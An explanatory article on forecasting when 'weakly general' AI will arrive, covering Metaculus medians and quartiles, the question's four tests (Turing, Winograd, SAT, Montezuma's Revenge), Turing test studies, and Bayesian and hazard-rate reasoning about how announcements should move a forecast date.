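# Forecasting when weakly general AI will arrive, and how the median moves after announcements

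## Forecasts of a date: medians, ranges and who publishes them

Since January 2020, the forecasting website Metaculus has asked its users when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system, meaning one piece of software that can pass four tests. Two of them are the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from 1984. This standard is lower than most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Journalists still often quote the forecast as a gauge of how near AGI is.

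*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) is a Metaculus question with a closing date of 1 January 2200. On 20 June 2026, Metaculus published a forecast date of 23 June 2028, with a range from 11 November 2026 to March 2032, based on forecasts from about 1,700 people. The question was still open on 26 October 2026, when Metaculus counted about 1,800 forecasters.

### What a forecast of a date contains

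Each Metaculus forecaster spreads probability across possible dates, giving more to those that seem likelier. The site combines these forecasts into one distribution, called the community prediction. Its median is the date on which the total probability, counted from the earliest date, reaches 50%, and its quartiles are the dates on which that total reaches 25% and 75%.

So the June forecast amounted to a 25% chance by 11 November 2026 (less than five months away at the time), a 50% chance by 23 June 2028, and a 75% chance by March 2032. Some of the remaining 25% was probably on much later dates. In a 2025 forecast with a median of 2 May 2027, Metaculus showed a 1.5% chance of a date after 2200, which for practical purposes means never.

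The June range is lopsided. The lower quartile is about 19 months before the median, and the upper quartile is about 45 months after it. Each of these periods holds 25% of the probability, so an average month carries about 1.3 percentage points in the earlier period and about 0.6 in the later one. Forecasts of AI dates tend to be skewed this way because the event can't come before the present but can come arbitrarily late.

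Because of that lean, the modal date (the single most likely date) is often earlier than the median. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, from 2027 to 2028 while he and his colleagues were writing *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because that was still his modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent later compared the team's old modal dates with its new medians, which exaggerated how far the forecasters had moved.

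Some sites publish a mean instead of a median, and a small probability of a very late date can change the mean substantially. Moving 1.5% of the probability from 2027 to 2200 hardly changes the median but makes the mean more than two and a half years later (0.015 × 173). Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market that copies a harder Metaculus question, displays an "expected" year of about 2036. A gap between that year and a Metaculus median does not necessarily mean that forecasters disagree.

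The remaining wait is the time from the day of the forecast to its median date. On 20 June 2026 it was two years and three days. By 26 October the Metaculus median had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, and the wait was a little over ten months. The median moved by just under ten months, but the wait shrank by almost fourteen because four months had also passed. When an announcement is said to have "brought AGI closer", some of the reduction in the wait is therefore only the passage of time.

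Two forecasts can have the same median but very different ranges. An earlier Metaculus forecast for the weakly general AI question, made when 1,523 people had answered, had a median of 21 October 2027, only seven weeks later than the median of the forecast made in October 2026. The earlier forecast's quartiles were 25 December 2025 and 30 March 2032, more than six years apart. The October 2026 forecast's quartiles were 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, about half as far apart. The chance that the system would still not exist by spring 2032 was therefore one in four in the earlier forecast, whereas the later forecast gave the same chance that it would not exist by November 2029.

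The earlier quartile date of that newer range had already passed when Metaculus published it, even though the question was still unresolved. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the forecast is for the date on which a qualifying system became public. A forecaster may suspect that an existing system could pass all four tests and that the proof will come later. Some of the probability on past dates may also come from forecasts that people entered months before and never revised.

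### Who makes the forecasts

Anyone may join Metaculus, and the site scores participants and tracks their record over time, which gives them a reason to return when there is news, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. Metaculus has described its community as thousands of active forecasters, and it gives recent forecasts more weight when it pools them. It doesn't control who answers a question, so those who forecast AGI may well be people who already take it seriously.

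A typical betting-market contract pays out if AGI exists by the end of a stated year, so a price of 30 cents on the dollar corresponds roughly to a 30% chance. Each contract gives the cumulative probability for one year. *Forecasting AGI* treats a set of Manifold markets as a full distribution, in which the cumulative probability rises quickly at first and more slowly after 2029. The median is the year in which it crosses 50%. Manifold uses play money, so bettors who are wrong lose little besides their standing.

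The best-known series of AI researcher surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polls researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Surveys can produce two different kinds of range. In the background to its own question, Metaculus (2023) cites an early survey in which half of the researchers gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought even odds would not come until 2100 or later. Those figures measure how much the researchers disagree. Metaculus also cites a survey that pooled the answers into one distribution, with quartile dates running from 2040 to well past 2100. A pooled range combines disagreement between people with each person's own uncertainty.

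Selected panels aim to combine expertise with a fixed membership. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, made up of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments). LEAP's eighth round collected answers between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a median of 2050 for AGI from that round. The institute made this figure conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. This makes the median earlier than an unconditional one, because it excludes futures in which AGI arrives later or never.

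The AI Futures Project, the small team behind *AI 2027*, publishes the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which turns assumptions about AI progress into dates for a series of milestones. Team members also publish personal forecasts that take other evidence into account. Critics can see which assumption drives the model's dates, but a handful of people choose all the assumptions, so a change to the model can move the date even if nothing has happened in the world.

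One of the model's main inputs is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, quotes METR's definition, which bases the figure on more than a hundred software tasks. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, regardless of how long the AI itself runs.

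Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to METR's time horizon on the grounds that evaluators need tasks a machine can grade as success or failure, and that such tasks are tidier than real work. He argues from data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI that systems manage far shorter tasks in practice than METR's chart suggests. If he is right, a forecast that relies on the time horizon also overstates the length of the tasks AI can manage in practice.

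### The events behind the dates

These forecasters are mostly not predicting the same thing. The table gives the milestones in short form.

| Milestone | Who forecasts it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | One software system passes four named tests |
| General AI system | Metaculus, Manifold | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, plus tests of robotics and of expertise in many fields |
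| AGI | LEAP | By Lee's account: AI beats a top-10% professional in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost |
| High-level machine intelligence | AI Impacts surveys | Machines without human help do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
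| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | AI can do all parts of AI research |

In an adversarial Turing test the judges try to expose the machine, which makes it much harder to pass than a friendly chat. The difference between the two Metaculus questions suggests how much the definition affects the forecast. On 20 June 2026 the median was June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for the general AI system, a gap of more than four and a half years. The definitions probably account for most of that gap, although the two groups of forecasters are not identical. By 26 October the gap had narrowed to a little over three years, with the median for the general AI question at 8 November 2030.

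Medians from different forecasters are harder to compare. LEAP's 2050 and Metaculus's 2033 date from about the same time, but they come from different people using different definitions, and LEAP's forecast is also conditional. The published medians alone are not enough to work out how much each difference contributes to the seventeen-year gap.

Forecasts with the same date can also be about different events. According to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The Metaculus median for weakly general AI was also in 2027. But an AI that can do a laboratory's research would be a far greater change than one that passes an exam and finishes a video game. The research system could also arrive while the Metaculus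 question stays open, because no one has run the four tests on it.

The automated coder differs from the other milestones because it depends on a company's preference. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) the milestone requires. It does not cover conversation, robotics or any job outside software, and an automated coder could arrive without affecting most LEAP occupations.

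Labels can also mislead. In 2023 a headline in The Decoder announced "human-like AI by 2026", based on the January 2026 date from the weakly general AI question. The same article gave October 2031 for the harder question, which is much closer to what most readers would understand by human-like. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* used the Metaculus label and cited the Metaculus date, but its creator promised to settle it by whether industry experts agreed. One bettor wagered against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge*, although the experts could have ignored that test.

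Some forecasts don't define the event they predict. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee asks how anyone will grade that a year later. Without resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling a forecast, its author can claim that almost any impressive system fulfils it, and critics can deny that any does.

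### What counts as an announcement

The Metaculus question ends when someone publicly announces a system that meets its conditions. Long before then, forecasters revise their predictions in response to more ordinary announcements, and their effect on the median is disputed.

The plainest kind of announcement is a model release. *AI #196*, by Zvi, covers two from November 2026, OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of problems. It may come from the developer or from whoever runs the benchmark, and it may arrive weeks after the model does. Companies also make claims about their progress without releasing anything. That same month, OpenAI published figures on how its models' pretraining perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, had improved over time.

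A company has less influence over an outside evaluator's report than over its own statements. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Several well-known forecasters shortened their timelines afterwards. Zvi complained that people should have revised much earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. That assumes the companies' statements deserved belief at the time, and a forecaster who discounted them as self-interested could reasonably have waited for METR's estimate.

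## The four tests, and what a laboratory announcement says about them

To settle Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, a system has to pass four tests. It has to pass a Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. It has to score 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It has to match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, using only images of the exam pages. And it has to learn to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. An older wording of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, describes these as tasks that a typical college-educated person could complete easily.

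A single system has to pass all four tests. Metaculus requires it to be "unified", meaning that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a game. This requirement rules out a set of specialised programs behind a shared interface. It's less clear whether it rules out a chatbot that writes and runs its own small game-playing program, which is how a coding model of 2026 might well approach an Atari game.

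A public demonstration is enough to settle the question, and so is a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. There is no official examiner. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The date that counts is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, so a vote in 2028 could settle the question with a date in 2027.

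### A Turing test modelled on a defunct contest

The Turing test must be the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest. The organisers gave a bronze medal to the best entry and reserved the silver, which no program ever won, for one that could fool the judges in text.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the rules of the finals from archived pages. Four judges, four bots and four people took part in four rounds. In each round a judge questioned one bot and one person by instant message for 25 minutes. A bot that fooled half the judges would have won silver. In 2019 the organisers switched to a format without judges, then ended the contest.

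Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) depended on an outside institution. It attracted five forecasters, whose median was July 2031. Metaculus closed it as "ambiguous" on 27 October 2021, about a month after it opened, presumably because there was no longer a prize to award. The weakly general AI question avoids this problem because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, which anyone can stage, although nobody now has the authority to say which details of the test matter.

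Metaculus also asked about this test alone, in *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026*, which drew 791 forecasters. In December 2024 the question was closed and awaiting resolution, with the community prediction at 60%.

### What the Turing test experiments found

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence that an existing system could pass. Its results had circulated as a preprint since 2025. The judge chats with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, knowing that one of them is a machine, and after five minutes has to say which is the person. A judge who can't tell them apart will mistake the machine for the person half the time, so 50% counts as a pass.

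The experimenters recruited 126 students from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They told some of the AI systems to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time with that persona, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. When the experimenters told the systems only that they were taking part in a Turing test, the figures fell to 36% and 38%.

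The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as a check on the judges. They picked ELIZA as the human only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that ELIZA would have passed by this sort of standard in 1966.

A second experiment gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes instead of five. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa's result was the same as in the shorter test, which suggests that the extra ten minutes didn't help judges much, although samples of this size could miss a moderate effect. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had in the shorter test, but this is weak evidence that extra time helps judges, because the experimenters changed the model as well as the length.

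Other researchers have asked people to judge finished text. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read online group discussions and correctly identified the human ones 61% of the time. Llama 3 70B produced more convincing discussions than GPT-4o, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to classify. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes a much larger study, in which 1,904 people judged answers from humans and GPT-4, and 1,920 judged answers from humans and GPT-5. Each person made a single judgement, and the two GPT models also served as judges. Experiments like these can measure how human a piece of writing looks, but not what happens when a suspicious judge asks a follow-up question.

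That matters because most of the difficulty is in the follow-up. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. A judge who finds a weak point can spend the rest of the conversation on it. In 2023, the post's author found that two minutes of unpractised questioning on a public website was usually enough to spot a bot, but the models have improved a great deal since then.

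The fifteen-minute experiment is fairly close in length to a 25-minute Loebner round. The judges differ more. Most judges in Jones and Bergen's experiments made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings, and they tended to read typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. An expert might instead ask for something commercial chatbots refuse to provide, or for a feat no person could manage in ten seconds. Students did slightly better than the online recruits. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests this may be because they could quiz each other about the campus. Dolan lists computer scientists and trained judges as subjects for future research.

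A capable model can also fail by showing more knowledge than a person would have. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that a person asked for the population of Norway will probably say "no idea". The drop from 73% to 36% without the persona fits his point. Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires.

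The criterion also includes the word "reliably", and a contest with four judges is a noisy measure of reliability. Suppose that each judge decides independently and that a bot needs to fool at least two of the four. A perfect imitation, which each judge would pick half the time, would win silver in only 69% of contests. A bot would win 81% of contests at GPT-5's rate of 59%, and 45% at GPT-4.5's rate of 36% without its persona. The last two figures assume that expert judges are as easy to fool as paid volunteers, which nobody has tested. A single win would therefore be weak evidence, and "reliably" could mean a series of contests.

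### Pronouns, school mathematics and an Atari game

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that only the Atari game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Even if all three results are right, they come from different models, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. Judging from general progress, a newer model could probably match the three results, but no one appears to have published a run of all four tests on a single system.

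A Winograd schema is a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun means. In "The jug didn't fit under the shelf because it was too tall," "it" means the jug, but if "tall" is changed to "low," "it" means the shelf. The question requires a "robust" set, such as Winogrande, on which people score above 90%. Early sets were small, and a program could sometimes find the answer from word associations without understanding the scene. Models that write software and prove theorems can very likely handle such sentences, but crediting GPT-3 with the skill does not show that it scores 90% on a robust set.

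In 2016, a score of 600 out of 800 was the 75th percentile on the SAT. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) describes the requirement as roughly 75% accuracy, which confuses a student's rank with the share of questions answered correctly. AI's ability to do the mathematics is no longer in doubt. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, includes the company's reported score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

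Training data could be the obstacle on the SAT test. The question's older wording requires that a system have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. Large language models learn from web text that very probably contains far more than ten, and companies rarely disclose what they used. Under a strict reading, almost no leading model would qualify, however good its mathematics. A lenient judge might accept a good result on an exam written after the model's training ended, but the older wording doesn't provide for that.

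*Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for learning programs because rewards are rare. The player has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before scoring anything, so a program that presses buttons at random almost never receives a reward to learn from. The time limit adds to the difficulty, because 100 hours at 60 frames a second is only 21.6 million frames, and programs that learn by trial and error have often used many times that number.

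Progress on Montezuma's Revenge has been slower than forecasters expected. Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021) asked for the best score by February 2023 from a system without built-in knowledge of the game. The median forecast was about 1.08 million points, and the actual best score was 43,791. A score doesn't show how many rooms the program explored or how long it trained, so even a higher one would not have shown whether the criterion was met. In August 2025, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) was that AI would learn the game in under half an hour by 28 February 2026. That time limit is 200 times tighter than the one in the weakly general AI question. In March 2026, Mollick still listed an Atari game among the things left to do.

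Indirect evidence from newer models is more encouraging. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the goal and rules. AGI Society cites scores for Astra of 62.7% on the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% on one that keeps the model's reasoning between moves. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The Atari criterion was meant to capture this kind of fast learning. But nothing happens in the ARC-AGI-3 games until the player moves, whereas *Montezuma's Revenge* runs in real time and a badly timed jump is fatal. The criterion's phrase "equivalent of" 100 hours may allow a tester to pause the game while the model thinks. A model may also have read walkthroughs of the game, which dates from 1984, and the criteria don't specify whether that counts as learning it from the screen.

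### Someone has to run the tests

Laboratories publish results that matter to customers and rival researchers. Besides mathematics, the Astra results that AGI Society lists cover using a computer, automating office work, operating a command line and answering expert questions, none of which is one of the four tests. For Turing's imitation game, the comparison's only evidence comes from earlier GPT models.

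A Turing test also takes more work to run than an automated benchmark. Jones and Bergen needed nearly 500 people across their experiments, and by the time their journal article appeared in May 2026, OpenAI had moved well beyond GPT-4.5. A company also has little to gain from advertising that its product passes for a person. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and Bergen warns that people could use such systems to extract social security numbers.

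A delay in testing doesn't necessarily delay the resolution date, since the judges may use the day the system was released. But if they think its capabilities became public only with the test report, the date could be years later. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when a system will be good enough, whether anyone will test it, and whether the judges will use the release date or the report date.

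### Why the hardest test sets the date

A system meets the criteria only when it can pass all four tests, so the date for meeting them can't be earlier than the date for passing any one test. Likewise, the chance that a system passes all four by the end of a given year is at most the chance that it passes the hardest one by then.

Suppose the chances of passing by some date are 0.60 for the Turing test, 0.80 for the Atari game, and 0.98 each for the Winograd schemas and the SAT. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is the product of these numbers.

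| Situation | Turing test | Atari game | Winograd schemas | SAT | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 46.1% |
| The SAT becomes certain | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 47.0% |
| The Atari game becomes certain | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 57.6% |
| The Turing test improves | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 57.6% |

Certainty that the SAT criterion will be met adds less than one percentage point to the forecast. Partial progress on the Turing test adds more than eleven, as much as solving the Atari game completely. An announcement of record results in mathematics should therefore change the forecast very little through the SAT criterion, though it could matter indirectly if it suggests that the same model is also better at conversation or games. The size of that revision should depend on how much more likely the announcement would be if the harder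 tests were within reach than if they were not.

The four tests are probably not independent, because one general advance can improve performance on several at once. With the same four starting chances, the joint probability could be anything from 36% to 60%, depending on how the outcomes overlap. It reaches 60% if every system that passes the Turing test also passes the other three. In that case the forecast depends only on the Turing test, so news about the SAT or the Atari game doesn't change it.

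### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

In October 2025, the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) was 10 May 2029, and the median for Anthony's question on weakly general AI was 17 October 2027, nearly 19 months earlier. Forecasters apparently expected a system to pass the four tests in Anthony's question, one of them a Turing test, before any system passed the long, informed, adversarial Turing test.

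This is a contradiction only if the Loebner type of test is at least as hard as the long one. Every weakly general system could then pass the long test too, so the long test couldn't have the later median. If the Loebner type is easier, systems might convince half the judges in 25-minute rounds in 2027 but not pass a longer test with better-informed judges until 2029. The words "long" and "informed" suggest that the long test is harder, and the Loebner rules support that reading. The two questions also drew different crowds, 175 forecasters on one and about 1,700 on the other, so perhaps nobody held both views.

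The harder Metaculus question, with its two-hour adversarial test, has a later median and later quartiles than the long Turing test, as it should. In October 2025 its median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. The median for the long Turing test was May 2029, with quartiles of November 2026 and October 2033.

Metaculus's forecasts for two versions of the Turing test are harder to reconcile. The site showed an 85% chance that, before 2030, an AI would pass the version in a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. The quartile dates for the long Turing test imply a chance between 50% and 75% by then. Either forecasters considered the bet's version easier, or two groups gave different answers to much the same question. Given differences this large, the 19-month gap is weak evidence that anyone ignored the criteria.

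Even with an easier Turing test, the weakly general AI forecast was hard to meet. If the other three tests had the chances in the table and all four results were independent, a 50% chance of passing everything by October 2027 would require about a 65% chance of passing the Turing test. Someone would also have to demonstrate the result or credibly claim it.

Some bettors clearly read the resolution criteria. The Manifold bettor who cited *Montezuma's Revenge* also mentioned the requirement for a unified system. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished the five-minute Turing test from the stricter version in a Metaculus forecast, and thought only the stricter one was useful for deciding when AGI had arrived.

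Many people also seem to answer a looser question about "AGI". In October 2025 the "key factors" users had attached to Anthony's question included a war over Taiwan, limits on power grids and chip exports, contracts for computing capacity, and a joke about an AI entering art school in Vienna. None concerned pronoun puzzles, the SAT or an Atari game, and only one, about reliable chains of agent actions, concerned what a system can do. Few users vote on these factors (the most popular had 27 votes), so they are weak evidence about the other forecasters. In May 2023 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the criteria by July 2024. *On the Loebner Silver Prize* makes the more substantial complaint that it was hard to imagine how anyone would build one that passed the Turing test by then.

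A forecaster who reads the criteria carefully may also give an early date. Because the author and two experts settle disputes, the forecaster may expect them to excuse a missing Atari run or an unknown number of SAT exams once a system is obviously capable. That forecaster will give nearly the same date as someone who never read the criteria, and readers can't distinguish the two from the median.

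Their reactions to news should differ more. Someone who applies the criteria strictly has good reason to revise after a Turing test with expert judges or a complete run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, but little reason to after a record in research mathematics. Someone forecasting "AGI" in a general sense would probably give the mathematics more weight than the game.

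## How one forecaster should revise a distribution of dates

News changes a forecaster's median only by changing the whole distribution, which the forecaster should revise using Bayes' rule. For each possible date, the forecaster estimates how probable the news would have been if weakly general AI were going to arrive on that date, and multiplies the date's old probability by that estimate. The forecaster then scales all the products by the same factor so that they add up to 100%. This shifts probability toward the dates under which the news was more likely.

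A simpler version has only two possible worlds, one fast and one slow. In each, the wait for the system is exponentially distributed, so its chance of arriving in the coming month stays the same until it arrives. The median wait is two years in the fast world and ten years in the slow one, and the forecaster gives the two worlds even odds.

After t years, the chance that the system still hasn't arrived is 2^(−t/2) in the fast world and 2^(−t/10) in the slow one. The overall median is about 4.06 years, the t at which these two numbers average one half. By then, the chance that the system has arrived is about 75% in the fast world and 25% in the slow one.

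### How strongly the news favours an early date

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of news is in one world than in the other. If a laboratory would announce a certain result with 99% probability in the fast world and 90% in the slow one, the ratio is 1.1. Even odds on the fast world then become 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52.4%. The overall median falls by two months, to about 3.89 years. A ratio of 1.5 would instead lower it by nearly eight months, to about 3.41 years.

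The table gives the waits in years. A ratio below 1 favours the slow world.

| Likelihood ratio for the fast world | Chance of the fast world | Wait to 25% | Wait to 50% (median) | Wait to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 40% | 1.75 | 4.91 | 12.90 |
| 1 (no news) | 50% | 1.48 | 4.06 | 10.72 |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.43 | 3.89 | 10.20 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.29 | 3.41 | 8.63 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.07 | 2.71 | 6.20 |

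However strong the evidence, it can't bring the median below two years, because that is the median in the fast world itself.

Impressive news can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the fast and slow worlds differ mainly in how soon a system can fool expert judges, a record in research mathematics is about equally likely in both. Such a record therefore changes the forecast little, as does certainty about the SAT.

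To estimate how far a small revision moves the median, the forecaster can take the change in the chance of arrival by the old median date and divide it by the probability per year around that date. For example, a ratio of 1.1 raises the chance of arrival within 4.06 years from 50% to 51.2%. The distribution has about 6.9 percentage points per year at that point, so the median moves by 1.2/6.9 = 0.17 years, or about two months. The same news moves the median less when more probability is concentrated around it. In Metaculus's forecast of June 2026, the density near the median was probably about one percentage point a month, so news that changed the chance of arrival by June 2028 by one point should have moved the median by about a month.

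Likelihood ratios from separate pieces of news multiply, as QuantEcon's *Likelihood Ratio Processes and Bayesian Learning*, a lecture from an online economics course, sets out. Four pieces with ratios of 1.1 together shift the odds nearly as much as one piece with a ratio of 1.5. But a forecaster can only multiply the ratios if the pieces are independent within each world. A launch post, an approving quotation from a benchmark's maker and a week of headlines are often based on the same test run, and a forecaster who applies a new ratio for each counts that run three times.

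### News that the forecaster already expected

Before a release, the forecaster doesn't know whether it will happen but can work out what each outcome would do to the forecast. The weighted average of those possible forecasts has to equal today's:

P(arrival by 2030) = P(release) × P(arrival by 2030, given the release) + P(no release) × P(arrival by 2030, given no release)

This follows from basic probability, because if the system arrives by 2030, it does so either in a future where the release happened or in one where it didn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, named the rule in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, and statisticians know it as the law of total expectation.

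Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2030, is 90% sure that a certain model will come out this year, and would raise the forecast to 61% if it did. If p is the forecast should the model not come out, then 0.60 = 0.90 × 0.61 + 0.10 × p, and p is 0.51. The forecaster should therefore go up one percentage point if the model is released and down nine if it isn't. If the forecaster feels that a missed release would only justify a cut to 58%, the forecasts are inconsistent, and today's should be 60.7%.

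The effect on the median can be even more lopsided. In the two-world example, the announcement with a ratio of 1.1 had a 99% chance in the fast world and a 90% chance in the slow one. The chance of no announcement was therefore 1% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one, a ratio of 0.1. The announcement lowers the median wait from 4.06 years to 3.89. If it never comes, the chance of the fast world falls to 9% and the median wait more than doubles, to 8.75 years.

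There is seldom a single moment when a release clearly fails to happen. A company postpones it by a month, then by another, so a forecaster who expected occasional delays should lower the forecast gradually as the plausible release dates pass. The forecaster should make the full nine-point cut only when the year ends or the company cancels the model.

A model released on time can also push the forecast later if it is weaker than an early date would have required. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes such a revision by a researcher at an AI safety organisation. At the start of 2025 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development by the start of 2029. After GPT-5 he lowered this to about 15%. His odds fell from 1:3 to about 1:5.7, so he treated the year's evidence as roughly half as likely if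 full automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't.

Some of that drop would have been right even if the model hadn't disappointed, because time had passed by GPT-5's release in August and the deadline hadn't moved. If the chance of success is constant from month to month, a 25% chance over four years falls to about 22% after seven months without success.

### What happens to the date while nothing happens

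The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is constant, the median wait is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the hazard. A median wait of 730 days corresponds to a hazard of about 0.095% a day. Each day that passes without the system arriving leaves the median wait at 730 days, so the median date moves one day later.

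If an announcement raises the hazard by 10%, the median wait falls from 730 days to 730 / 1.1, or about 664 days, and the median date moves 66 days earlier. After 66 days without an arrival, the wait is still 664 days, so the median date is back where it started. The forecaster still believes the news, and without it the date would by then be 66 days later. But on a chart of median dates, the announcement's effect looks temporary.

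A flat line on such a chart can also hide a lot of news. If the median date is two years away and the forecaster keeps it the same for a year, the median wait falls from 730 days to 365. If each forecast assumes a constant hazard, the forecaster must have doubled the hazard rate over that year.

A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard also learns from a year without an arrival. In the two-world example, such a year is more likely in the slow world (93%) than in the fast one (71%), so the chance of the fast world falls from 50% to 43%. Over that year, the median wait grows from 4.06 years to 4.62, and the median date moves almost 19 months later.

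How much a forecaster should revise after another year without AGI depends on how many such years came before it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, developed a family of rules that treat the failure to build AGI so far as a run of unsuccessful trials. The simplest is Laplace's rule, under which the chance of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(n + 2). Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, counts 65 failed years between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth Conference on AI, and 2021. Laplace's rule then gives a 1.49% chance for the following year, and one more failure lowers this only to 1.47%. These rules ignore what researchers achieved in those years, so they are better as a starting point than as a forecast for 2026.

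Many forecasters think the hazard is rising because the systems keep improving. In that case, the median date slips by less than a day for each day that passes without arrival. If arrival is equally likely on every day of the next four years and impossible afterwards, the median is two years away. After a year without arrival, three years remain and the median is 18 months away, so the date has slipped by six months. For any distribution, the slip per day equals today's probability per day divided by twice the probability per day at the median date. This is half a day in the four-year example, one day with a constant hazard, and about one and a half days at the start of the two-world example.

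Metaculus's June 2026 forecast had a median wait of 734 days, almost the same as in the constant-hazard example, but its distribution was wider. With a constant hazard, the 25% date would have been ten months away and the 75% date four years away. In the Metaculus forecast, they were less than five months and nearly six years away. A mixture of fast and slow worlds produces that kind of spread, and so does a crowd in which some people expect the system very soon and others don't. If the mixture is the better description, each quiet month should have pushed the median date back by more than a month.

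### When the quartile dates move and the median doesn't

News does not move the median if the news was just as likely with the system arriving before the median date as after it. Each half of the distribution then keeps its 50%, although probability may shift a lot within either half.

A forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 30% to the years 2028 to 2030, and 50% to later years or never, which puts the median at the end of 2030. A university then announces that it will run all four tests in 2027, with expert judges. The announcement doesn't change the later 50% if no system in those futures is good enough until after 2030. It matters in futures where a system is good enough in 2027 but nobody would have tested it until a year or two later, so the forecaster might move ten percentage points from 2028–2030 to 2027. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the 25% date moves from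 the middle of 2028 to the end of October 2027, and the median stays at the end of 2030.

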